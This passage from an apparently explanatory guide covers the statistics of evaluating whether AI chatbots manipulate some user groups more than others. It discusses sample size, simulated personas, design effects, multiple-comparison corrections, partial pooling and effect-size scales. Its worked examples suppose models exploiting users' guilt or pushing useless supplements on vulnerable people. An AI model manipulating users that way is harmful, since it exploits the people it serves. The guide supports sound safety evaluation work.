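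Either way, the study had about half as many participants as Sabour and colleagues' study, but could have detected a smaller difference, relative to its overall effect of 0.36, than theirs could in a single kind of decision. It could compare women with men because there were nearly equal numbers of each. But its oldest participant was 54 and all participants had used a chatbot before, so it could not show whether elderly people or people new to chatbots are more vulnerable.

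### Ways to gain precision, and their costs

Researchers can recruit more people. Sabour and colleagues paid each participant about £8 for roughly an hour. At that rate, paying the 196 people in the earlier example would cost about £1,600, and paying the 3,140 needed for a 5-point difference would cost about £25,000.

Oversampling a small group so that it makes up half the sample instead of a tenth cuts the number of participants needed from 8,700 to 3,140. But researchers then need about 1,570 members of that group, and may have to screen 15,700 people to find them unless the recruitment platform already records the trait. They also have to weight the results to estimate the average effect in the population. Adding more people from the majority helps much less. With 200 members of the smaller group, half in each arm, the standard error of D cannot fall below 3.5 points no matter how many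 other people take part, so the study can't reliably detect a difference smaller than 10 points.

Measuring beliefs before the conversation is usually cheaper than recruiting more participants. If initial and final beliefs have a correlation of r within each group and arm, adjusting for initial beliefs multiplies the required sample by about 1 − r². With r = 0.7, the required sample falls from 3,140 people to about 1,600. The main drawback is that participants who have just stated an opinion may defend it more firmly, or guess what the study is about. If the outcome is an action, such as signing a petition, there may be nothing equivalent to measure beforehand.

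Within-person designs can need even fewer participants. If each person meets both the AI and the control condition, and their two outcomes correlate at r, the required sample is multiplied by (1 − r)/2. With r = 0.5, about 780 people are enough to detect the 5-point difference.

When each participant has several conversations, one can affect the next. A participant who notices a false promise may distrust everything that follows, and if one group notices more often, the design itself creates a difference between groups. Asif and colleagues varied the order of conditions, which stops any one condition from always coming first but doesn't remove this influence. Their results suggest it could matter, since they report effects that lasted a week and slower recovery after three or more manipulative interactions.

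Researchers can also pool studies. Sixteen experiments with 196 people each, all with the same design, contain enough people to detect a 5-point difference. The safest method is to calculate D within each experiment and then average the results, so that differences between experiments don't pass for differences between groups. The experiments need comparable outcomes, control conditions and definitions of the groups, which few studies of AI manipulation share so far. (A few experiments with tens of thousands of participants avoid this difficulty.)

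Pooling also requires every estimate of D, including the non-significant ones. If researchers publish only significant differences, the average of the published estimates in this example will be about 16 points instead of 5, and adding more studies will not correct the error.

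## With simulated users, what counts as the sample size?

An evaluator can run thousands of conversations with simulated users without recruiting anyone, but a thousand conversations with ten personas are not a thousand independent observations, just as a thousand answers from ten people would not be. The hundred conversations with each persona all start from the same text. If that text mentions a recent bereavement, and this leads the model under test to exploit the user's guilt, it may do so in all hundred. Conversations often share a scenario too, and usually the same simulator (the model that plays the user) and the same model under test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that ignoring this dependence in psychology experiments on language models makes confidence intervals too narrow.

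### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike conversations with the same persona are. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between personas. It is 0 if the persona makes no difference and 1 if all conversations with a given persona turn out the same way. With m conversations per persona, the variance of the average outcome is larger than it would be for independent conversations by a factor called the design effect:

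design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent conversations that would be equally precise. With 10 personas, 50 conversations each and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 500 conversations are worth about 46. Running 1,000 conversations instead raises this only to 48, and no number of conversations with these personas can raise it above 10/0.2 = 50. Writing more personas helps much more, as the effective size of 500 conversations shows:

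| Personas × conversations each | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 50 | 145 | 46 | 13 |
| 50 × 10 | 345 | 179 | 65 |
| 500 × 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The values of ρ in the table are realistic for tests of language models. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at about 0.74 for a mathematics test whose problems are variants of shared templates, and at about 0.04 for programming tasks from shared code repositories. Across repeated draws of 100 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score 51% of the time. The value for personas could fall anywhere in this range, so evaluators have to estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier results. Qiu recommends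 a pilot with at least 15 sources and warns that a value estimated for one model may not hold for another.

Ignoring ρ can easily make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose an evaluator writes five personas of older users and five of younger ones, and runs 50 conversations with each persona. The model uses a manipulative tactic in 30% of the conversations with older personas and 20% of those with younger ones. If she treats all 500 conversations as independent, the standard error of the 10-point gap is 3.8 points and p is 0.009. If ρ is 0.2, the standard error is √10.8 times as large, or 12.6 points, and p is about 0.45. Even if age made no difference, treating the conversations as independent would give a significant result in about 55% of such studies.

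### Ten texts or a whole group

The right standard error depends on what the evaluator claims. If she claims only that the model manipulates more often with one set of five user descriptions than with the other, perhaps because a product uses exactly these ten, then only the variation between repeated conversations matters, and the standard error is about 3.4 points. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post on the same problem in psychology, points out that ignoring the choice of materials is not always an error. But if she claims that the model manipulates older users more often, her five descriptions of older users are a sample of the many she could have written, and the standard error has to include the variation between descriptions.

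The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about words in 1973. Researchers would test many participants on a few nouns and a few verbs, check that the result would hold for other participants, and then draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the analysis treated the words as a fixed effect, which covers only the items tested, instead of a random effect, which treats them as a sample from a larger set. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, the usual tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. The 55% in the example above is an error of the same size.

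In 2012, Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny applied the argument to social psychology, where the materials are often photographs of faces or descriptions of people. Tal Yarkoni later extended it to everything else a study holds constant, such as the task and the instructions. In a test with simulated users, these include the scenarios and the simulator. If every conversation is about a sleeping aid, the results may not hold for pension advice, no matter how many personas the evaluator writes.

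### A model with crossed random effects

Psycholinguists responded to Clark by running separate tests over participants and over words. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, argued for using one multilevel model instead. The same kind of model suits a test in which every persona meets every scenario, which statisticians call a crossed design:

Y = b₀ + b₁ × G + u + v + w × G + z + e.

Y is the outcome of one conversation, for instance a judge model's rating of how manipulative the replies were on a 0-to-100 scale. G is 1 if the persona represents group A and 0 if it represents group B. The other terms are:

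- b₀ is the average rating for group B.
- b₁ is the gap between the groups, which the evaluator wants to know.
- u is how far this persona lies from the average of its group.
- v is how far this scenario raises or lowers the rating for everyone.
- w is how much larger or smaller the gap between the groups is in this scenario.
- z is anything particular to this persona in this scenario.
- e is the variation between repeated conversations with the same persona and scenario.

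The model treats u, v, w, z and e as random draws with a mean of zero and estimates how much each varies. With P personas per group, S scenarios and K conversations for each combination, the variance of the estimated gap is

2σᵤ²/P + σ_w²/S + 2σ_z²/(PS) + 2σₑ²/(PSK),

where each σ is the standard deviation of that term. There is no v in the formula because both groups meet the same scenarios, so a scenario that raises every rating cancels out. K appears only in the last part, so repeating conversations reduces only that part. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points for u, 6 for w, 5 for z and 20 for e.

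| Personas per group | Scenarios | Conversations per combination | Total conversations | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 500 | 7.2 points |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 | 7.1 points |
| 25 | 10 | 1 | 500 | 3.9 points |

Analysts often leave out w, which can make results look more certain than they are. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of how well AI systems grade short answers, found that models without such terms could give over-optimistic conclusions, because a system may be reliable on some questions and unreliable on others.

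Some designs don't let us estimate every term. In *Back in Style* (2026), a study of how faithfully simulators play their personas, each of eight personas met the same five scenarios once in each arm, so the data can't separate z from e. Comparing the arms doesn't require separating them. A test with only one simulator and one model under test can't measure how much the gap depends on either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) could estimate this kind of variation for AI agents because its data covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent).

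### Clustered standard errors

A simpler method works when conversations share only one thing, such as the persona. The evaluator computes the average as usual but replaces the ordinary standard error with a clustered one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula as

clustered SE = √(SE² + C/n²),

where n is the number of observations. To calculate C, the evaluator takes every ordered pair of observations from the same cluster, multiplies their deviations from the overall mean, and adds up the products. If observations in a cluster tend to deviate in the same direction, C is positive and the standard error grows.

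Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave as much precision as about 1,030 independent questions would. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

When comparing groups, evaluators should cluster at the level where the trait varies. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, clusters on participants because traits such as gender differ between participants but not between one participant's conversations. With simulated users, evaluators should cluster on the persona.

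*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that makes the calculation easy. The library takes a table of results with one row per item. To allow for clustering, it uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters at random from the data and records how much the average changes. It also runs paired tests and power calculations. But the paper describes no model with crossed random effects, so evaluators whose conversations share both personas and scenarios will need general statistical software.

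Neither method works well with few clusters. In Qiu's experiments, the cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two code repositories. With one repository they never did, because there was nothing to resample. Qiu raised coverage to between 93% and 98% by estimating ρ from other data and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. But coverage still fell as low as 76% for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Counting a persona as manipulated if any of 16 conversations contains a tactic would probably cause a similar problem.

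### When paired comparisons help

Pairing can recover much of the lost precision. The evaluator writes each persona in two versions that differ only in age, then analyses the difference in scores within each pair, so that whatever the two versions share cancels out. If the two versions' scores have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of the comparison by a proportion equal to the correlation between them. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third for a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives a half.) Pairing doesn't help if the scores are uncorrelated, and it reduces precision if they are negatively correlated.

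In the earlier example, the gap between older and younger personas was 10 points. Suppose that the true manipulation rates of the two versions of a persona correlate at 0.8. The same 500 conversations would then give:

| Design | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| 5 older and 5 younger personas, unrelated, 50 conversations each | 12.6 points |
| 10 matched pairs, 25 conversations per version | 5.2 points |
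| 50 matched pairs, 5 conversations per version | 3.8 points |

The 10-point gap would be significant with 50 pairs but not with 10. It is hard to change one trait in a persona without also changing other things the text implies.

Giving every persona the same scenarios is also a form of pairing. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) compares models' emotional reactions to the same headlines under different personas. The paper treats its chi-squared tests as exploratory because they don't account for the repeated headlines. Such tests can be overconfident because they treat repeated answers to one headline as independent, or too cautious because they ignore the overlap in headlines between personas.

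### Small evaluations

Most of these intervals assume that averages follow a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem (CLT) guarantees only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this assumption on simulated evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it even less often with fewer questions.

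The usual standard error is most obviously wrong when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If a model manipulates the user in none of 20 conversations, the standard error is zero, as if the evaluator could be certain that the model never manipulates. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 0 to 16%. The Wilson interval also assumes that the conversations are independent, so it is too narrow if all 20 used the same persona.

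For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. Their simulations gave this model an advantage because they drew the true values from the distribution it assumed. When they changed that distribution, the model still generally did no worse than the normal approximation. They accept that the usual methods work with thousands of independent questions, so they disagree with Miller mainly about small evaluations. A test with 5,000 conversations but only ten personas is a small evaluation if its conclusions are about groups.

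### What a factorial design can estimate

Evaluators often create personas by combining every value of several traits, which is called a factorial design. Suppose six traits have two values each, which makes 64 personas, and each persona has one conversation in each of four scenarios. If the model manipulates in about 25% of the 256 conversations, and we generously treat them as independent, the design gives:

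| What the evaluator estimates | Conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two values of one trait, averaged over the others | 128 against 128 | Standard error of 5.4 points |
| Whether that gap depends on a second trait | Four sets of 64 | Standard error of 10.8 points |
| Rate for one combination of all six traits | 4 | If one of the four contains manipulation, a 95% interval of 5% to 70% |

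Every conversation contributes to the average for every trait, so the design estimates these averages efficiently. But with only four conversations each, it provides almost no information about individual personas. Even if all 64 personas had the same true manipulation rate of 25%, about three would show manipulation in at least three of the four by chance.

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test whether information about a user changes how well models understand emotions. The study combined three values each of gender, age, religion and ethnicity to make 81 personas, and used 33 questions from an established test. If a model answers each question once per persona, it gives 891 answers for each value of a trait, but only 33 for each persona. Several models were less accurate when the profile described a Muslim, a non-binary person or someone over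 65.

Their statistical model has fixed effects for the traits and a random effect for the question. It allows some questions to be harder than others, but it doesn't allow a trait to matter more on some questions than on others, which is what w represents above. Suppose an AI model gets one question wrong for all 27 Muslim personas and right for everyone else, and religion makes no difference on the other 32 questions. Its accuracy is then 3 points lower for Muslim users than for other users. The analysis treats these as 27 separate wrong answers, even though they all come from one question and a different set of questions might show no gap.

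Factorial designs also make it easy to mistake two separate effects for an intersection. Suppose a model manipulates in 20% of conversations with young, wealthy personas, and that old age and poverty each add 10 percentage points. The rate for old, poor personas is then 40%, higher than the 30% for either trait alone, but only because the two effects add up. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tested the common rule that reports an intersection whenever a combination differs more from the average than each of its traits does. On artificial data in which no traits interacted, this rule, applied with a standard significance test, wrongly flagged an average of 66 of 738 combinations. Their own method, which compares each combination with the sum of its separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09.

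To get real answers from models, Rahul and colleagues generated 10,000 personas of Indians with six traits and asked models to rate each persona's personality and mental state. They tested only pairs of trait values shared by at least 50 personas. Across 13 open models, their method flagged 3.0% of the pairs on average, compared with 7.1% for the common rule. Many combinations of caste and class had too few personas to test, so they also changed these two traits in individual personas, separately and together. They found an interaction between the two in 12 of the 13 models.

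## What happens when many groups are compared at once?

When two groups are equally vulnerable, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference between them. With 20 independent tests and no real differences, the chance that none is significant is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. An evaluator using a factorial design can have thousands of such tests.

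The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of groups. Seven traits with two values each make 128 personas, which form 128 × 127/2 = 8,128 pairs. If the model treats all the personas alike, an evaluator who tests every pair at the 5% level will find about 406 significant differences on average. These false differences may look like a consistent pattern, because each persona belongs to 127 pairs, and one that scores high by chance will appear to differ from dozens of others. Comparing averages for each trait takes far fewer tests. For example, the 81 personas of Fang and colleagues form 3,240 pairs but have only 12 trait values between them.

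### Aspirin and star signs

A famous warning about subgroups comes from a trial of heart attack treatments. *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported that, among 17,187 patients, 9.4% of those given aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo. When the researchers divided the patients by star sign, aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% for those born under Gemini or Libra and lower them by 28% for everyone else.

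Directly testing the difference between the two effects, which is usually the right approach, doesn't reveal the error. The effects are about 3.1 standard errors apart, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. This would be valid if the researchers had chosen Gemini and Libra in advance. But twelve signs form 66 pairs, and the pair with the worst results will often look bad by chance.

The EBCTCG, which pools the results of breast cancer trials, lists this result beside one from ISIS-1, an earlier trial of the drug atenolol. Over the first two days, the drug seemed to reduce deaths by 71% among people born under Leo, with no significant benefit for any other sign taken separately. When researchers counted deaths over about a week instead, Scorpio was the only sign with a significant benefit.

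The mistake is obvious with astrological signs, but ISIS-2 also found an equally large gap for a medically plausible subgroup. Aspirin appeared not to help people with diabetes, although another trial had suggested the opposite. An evaluator who finds that a model manipulates widowers most can probably think of a reason too, so a plausible explanation adds little evidence. The ISIS-2 group recommended judging the effect in an outlying subgroup more by the overall result than by the subgroup's own data.

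### Naming the most vulnerable group

Suppose an evaluator runs 50 independent conversations with each of the 128 personas, and the model's true manipulation rate is 25% for all of them. Each observed rate has a standard error of 6.1 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 128 observed rates will be about 2.6 standard errors above the true rate, or a little over 40%, and the lowest will be about 10%. The evaluator could wrongly report that the model manipulates one kind of user four times as often as another. If she ran 50 more conversations with the top persona, she should expect a rate of 25%.

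The bias remains when some groups really differ, because the highest measured rate is usually due partly to chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of the gaps between groups, including the highest rate minus the lowest, overstate the true gaps on average, especially when some groups are small. A simple bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, since it measures the uncertainty around an estimate that is already too high. On a standard income dataset, the usual summaries showed significant disparities in a model's performance, but the corrected measure did not.

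Their correction starts from a relationship that holds on average:

variance of the observed rates = variance of the true rates + average squared standard error.

If all 128 personas are equally vulnerable, their observed rates should therefore have a standard deviation of about 6.1 points. A much larger value would show that some personas differ, before the evaluator asks which ones.

### Three corrections on one set of results

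Suppose researchers test whether a chatbot's effect varies with each of eight traits. Without correction, five of the eight results below are significant. The last three columns show, for each method, the threshold each p-value must meet and whether the result is significant.

| Trait | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.001 | 0.00625, yes | 0.00625, yes | 0.00625, yes |
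| Education | 0.007 | 0.00625, no | 0.00714, yes | 0.01250, yes |
| Chatbot experience | 0.020 | 0.00625, no | 0.00833, no | 0.01875, yes |
| Income | 0.022 | 0.00625, no | 0.01000, no | 0.02500, yes |
| Gender | 0.041 | 0.00625, no | 0.01250, no | 0.03125, no |
| Living alone | 0.20 | 0.00625, no | 0.01667, no | 0.03750, no |
| Political side | 0.45 | 0.00625, no | 0.02500, no | 0.04375, no |
| First language | 0.80 | 0.00625, no | 0.05000, no | 0.05000, no |

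**Bonferroni** divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the result, 0.00625, to every p-value. Only age passes.

**Holm's method** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Age and education pass, and chatbot experience fails. Holm gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

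**Benjamini-Hochberg** also sorts the p-values, but compares the one at rank i with i × 0.05/8. It finds the highest rank that passes and counts every result up to that rank as significant. Income passes at rank 4, so the four smallest p-values all count, even though the one for chatbot experience is slightly above its own threshold.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the familywise error rate, the chance of making any false finding, to 5%, however the tests are related. Benjamini-Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee: it limits the false discovery rate, the average share of findings that are false. The original proof assumed independent tests, but statisticians have since extended it to some kinds of dependence. If no group differs, every finding is false and the two error rates are the same, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out in a simulation with 26 groups.

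*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) compares the methods on real data from a programme for premature and underweight infants. The programme's effect was significant at seven of eight sites without correction, at five after Bonferroni correction, and at six after controlling the false discovery rate.

All three methods reduce power. If one uncorrected test would detect a difference 80% of the time, Bonferroni lowers that chance to 53% with eight tests and to about 4% with 8,128. Researchers can therefore keep much more power by running fewer tests. They also have to count all their tests. For the star signs, multiplying the p-value of 0.002 by the 66 possible pairs gives 0.13, which is no longer significant.

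### Partial pooling

Corrections change which differences count as significant but leave the estimates alone, so the top persona's rate stays inflated. Gelman and colleagues prefer a hierarchical model, which treats the groups' true values as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the overall mean. They call this partial pooling. In its simplest form,

pooled estimate = overall mean + w × (group's own estimate − overall mean),

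w = variance of the true values/(variance of the true values + squared standard error).

Suppose the 128 personas again average 25%, but their observed rates have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The observed variance is 7.5², or 56.25, and sampling accounts for 37.5 of it. That leaves 18.75 for real differences, so w is 18.75/56.25, or ⅓. A persona with an observed rate of 43% gets a pooled estimate of 25 + ⅓ × 18 = 31%.

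Tested on its own, that persona appears to differ from the average (p = 0.003), but the pooled estimate has a 95% interval of about 24% to 38%, which includes the average. If the 43% came from 200 conversations instead of 50, w would be ⅔ and the pooled estimate would be 37%.

Partial pooling changes the estimates for small groups most, so it can understate the vulnerability of a small group that really is far more vulnerable than everyone else. Evaluators can reduce this problem by adding traits such as age to the model, so that it pulls each group's estimate towards the value expected for similar groups.

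The UK AI Security Institute has built software that applies this approach to AI evaluations. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES* that no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary when one hierarchical model estimates everything together. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated success rates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Pooling all the answers gives about 78% because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical model instead put overall performance about halfway between the two rates.

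Luettgau and colleagues' examples are capability benchmarks, and evaluators who compare user groups should be careful with the prior. This is the assumption, made before seeing the data, about how much groups vary, and it matters much more in small studies. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior favours standard deviations equivalent to less than 2 percentage points for a rate near 25%. Thousands of answers easily outweighed it, but with four user groups and 50 conversations each, it could pull a real difference almost to zero. Luettgau and colleagues accept that priors give researchers another choice to make, but argue that stating the choice explicitly lets others criticise it.

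They also suggest treating two systems as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely within the other's. But when a small group has little data, its interval can be wide enough to contain the majority's, and under this rule we would conclude that the small group is equally safe. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference between the groups and check whether it excludes every difference large enough to matter.

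*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes these models as largely absent from AI evaluation, although they are well established in other sciences.

### Choices that readers don't see

An evaluator who asks whether older users are more vulnerable has to decide who counts as old. Suppose she tries cut-offs that put the oldest 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of participants in the older group. Even if age makes no difference, the chance that at least one cut-off gives a significant result is about 15%. If she tries all five cut-offs on each of four unrelated outcomes, the chance rises to 1 − 0.85⁴, or nearly half. Trying different prompts and judge models can raise it further. If she reports only the most significant result, readers can't tell that she ran other tests, and a Bonferroni correction for the one reported test leaves the significance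 threshold at 0.05.

A researcher can get a misleading p-value even if she runs only one test. If she notices a gap among people over 70 and then sets the cut-off at 70, the p-value doesn't account for the fact that different data would have led her to a different test. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes a common remedy, multiverse analysis, in which analysts systematically vary the defensible choices and report how the conclusion changes. Conclusions can differ substantially even when no one intends to mislead. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI systems analysed the same data and reached different but defensible conclusions, depending on the underlying model and the persona it was given.

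The choice of judge model and prompt is particularly important because it changes the data themselves. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and labelled the texts with 18 language models, using several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They repeated each test with human labels and counted how often the conclusions disagreed.

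The largest models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time. (These figures average the error rate when human labels show a difference with the error rate when they don't.) Someone who deliberately searched the same models and prompts could do far more damage:

- For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one.
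- For 98.1% of the hypotheses with a significant difference, at least one combination hid it.
- For 68.3% of those, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a changed conclusion. The error rate was highest near the significance threshold, at close to 70%. The models were also from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Baumann and colleagues found that more capable models carried less risk. But even the accurate models they tested sometimes gave wrong conclusions, and differences between prompts accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so careful prompt wording offers little protection. Human labels helped more. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with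 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction.

An evaluator might use a judge model to label transcripts for manipulation, then compare groups of users on eight traits. If she also tried other judges and prompts but left them out of her report, correcting for multiple comparisons across the eight traits does not account for those attempts.

### Should evaluators correct at all?

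Some statisticians reject routine correction. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that it assumes chance is the main explanation for what researchers observe, and makes them miss real effects in order to avoid false ones. Gelman and colleagues object that two groups hardly ever have exactly equal effects. They worry more about estimates with the wrong sign or size, and think partial pooling deals with these better than stricter thresholds do.

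Their objection is more convincing for groups of people than for personas. Changing a persona's favourite sport may have almost no effect on a model's behaviour. If most true differences are close to zero, almost half the significant results in an uncorrected list will have the wrong direction.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that wrongly flagging a group is less of a problem than wrongly certifying that a model performs well for it. It therefore controls only the false discovery rate when flagging groups and keeps the stricter standard for certifying performance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to flag groups.

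Suppose missing a vulnerable group does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. A developer should then act whenever the probability that the group is vulnerable exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A hierarchical model can estimate that probability, which a p-value doesn't provide.

False alarms still do harm. A developer might limit the financial advice it gives older users who would have benefited from it, or focus on the wrong group. Lum and colleagues warn that retraining a model to remove a gap that doesn't exist will probably make it less useful to every group. On balance, a lenient threshold makes sense for deciding which groups to investigate, but not for announcing that a group is vulnerable.

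### Screening and confirmation

Evaluators can shortlist groups with a lenient threshold, then test only those groups on fresh data with a strict threshold. Suppose that 8 of the 128 personas have a true manipulation rate of 40% and the rest have the usual 25%. The evaluator can run at most 8,800 conversations and tests whether each persona's rate is above 25%.

| Plan | Vulnerable personas found | Expected false findings |
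|---|---|---|
| About 69 conversations with every persona, Bonferroni for 128 tests | About 3 of 8 | 0.05 |
| 50 conversations with every persona and no correction, then 200 new ones with each of the 12 or so that pass, Bonferroni for 12 tests | About 6 of 8 | 0.03 |

With the two-stage plan, the evaluator finds twice as many vulnerable personas from the same number of conversations. To keep the protection against false positives, she has to fix the cut-offs, outcomes, prompts and judge before the second stage. She should also estimate each persona's rate from the second-stage conversations alone, because including the first-stage ones would bring back the bias towards personas that looked vulnerable by chance.

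The screening still misses two of the eight vulnerable personas, so a group left off the shortlist may still be vulnerable. To support a claim about older users in general, the second stage also needs newly written personas, and preferably a different judge, because a judge that misreads one group's language in the screening will misread it again in the second stage.

Confirming a result with human participants requires recruiting a second sample, and a small group may not have enough members left to recruit. Developers may also update the model between the two stages. If the second stage then fails to confirm the result, the original finding may have been false, or the update may have changed the result.

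## How large is the difference, and on which scale?

Even after we rule out chance as the explanation for a difference between groups, its size can depend on the measure we use. Different measures can even rank the groups in opposite orders. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of people who buy a useless supplement from 10% to 20% in group A and from 40% to 55% in group B, with samples so large that we can ignore sampling error.

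| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B | More affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | AI rate − control rate | 10 points | 15 points | B |
| Risk ratio | AI rate / control rate | 2.0 | 1.4 | A |
| Odds ratio | AI odds / control odds | 2.25 | 1.83 | A |

The risk difference is the number of extra buyers per 100 people who meet the chatbot. The risk ratio is how many times as likely a person is to buy after meeting it. The odds ratio makes the same comparison using the number of buyers per non-buyer. It is close to the risk ratio when the outcome is rare, but not when it is common. Readers often confuse the two ratios, and here they would conclude that people in group B are 83% more likely to buy after meeting the chatbot, when the correct figure is 38%.

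The risk ratio also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. The share of people who refuse the supplement falls from 90% to 80% in group A, a ratio of 0.89, and from 60% to 45% in group B, a ratio of 0.75, so group B now looks more affected. The risk difference and the odds ratio each rank the groups the same way whether we count buyers or refusers.

### Why evaluators usually count harm in differences

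VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The risk ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second. A doctor with only 100 doses should therefore treat the second group. Similarly, a developer who can shield only 1,000 users from the supplement chatbot prevents 100 purchases by choosing group A and 150 by choosing group B.

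Their real example is lung cancer. Among non-smokers, the risk was 0.11% without asbestos exposure and 0.67% with it. Among smokers, it was 0.95% without exposure and 4.50% with it. The risk ratio is higher for non-smokers (6.1 against 4.7), but asbestos accounts for about 36 extra cases per 1,000 smokers and 6 per 1,000 non-smokers, so removing it from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

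Reviews of medical trials suggest that ratios vary less than differences do from one study to another, so ratios could better predict results in a new population. VanderWeele and Knol caution that this lower variation may partly reflect differences in statistical power. They recommend reporting both measures, but always including the difference because of its importance for public health. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work by epidemiologists also favours the difference.

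If two groups have different rates without the AI, and the AI has an effect, then the effects must differ on at least one of these scales. In the earlier example of two equally vulnerable groups, the chatbot raised the rate from 40% to 50% in one and from 20% to 30% in the other. The differences are equal, but the risk ratios are 1.25 and 1.5. Saying that the AI "affects the groups differently" therefore means little without the scale. In an example from *Stata tip 134* (Dow, Norton and Donahoe, 2019), one rate rises from 5% to 10% and another from 10% to 19%. The second effect is larger as a difference, smaller as a risk ratio and the same as an odds ratio.

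Readers also need the rate in the control group to convert an odds ratio into a number of people. In the policy task of Akbulut and colleagues, an odds ratio of 1.34 for signing a petition meant a rise from 34% to 40%. The same odds ratio would raise a rate of 5% to only 6.6%, and a rate of 90% to 92.3%.

### Differences that a change of scale removes

Purchases matter in themselves, but a belief score matters mainly as a sign of something hidden, such as how convinced a person is. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed why this makes comparisons harder. He imagined a memory experiment in which correct answers fall more steeply over time in one condition than in another. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on the curve linking the quality of a memory to correct answers, which researchers rarely know. Loftus drew four possible curves, all of which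 assume that better memories produce more correct answers. With two of them, people forgot faster in the condition with the steeper fall. With another they forgot equally fast in both conditions, and with the last they forgot more slowly in the condition with the steeper fall.

The same can happen with a 0-to-100 belief scale. Suppose everyone in group A moves from 50 to 60 and everyone in group B from 80 to 88. Group A has moved further in points, but people may need a stronger push to move one point near the end of the scale than in the middle. If conviction follows the log odds of the score, ln(score/(100 − score)), then group B's conviction has risen more, by 0.61 compared with 0.41 for group A.

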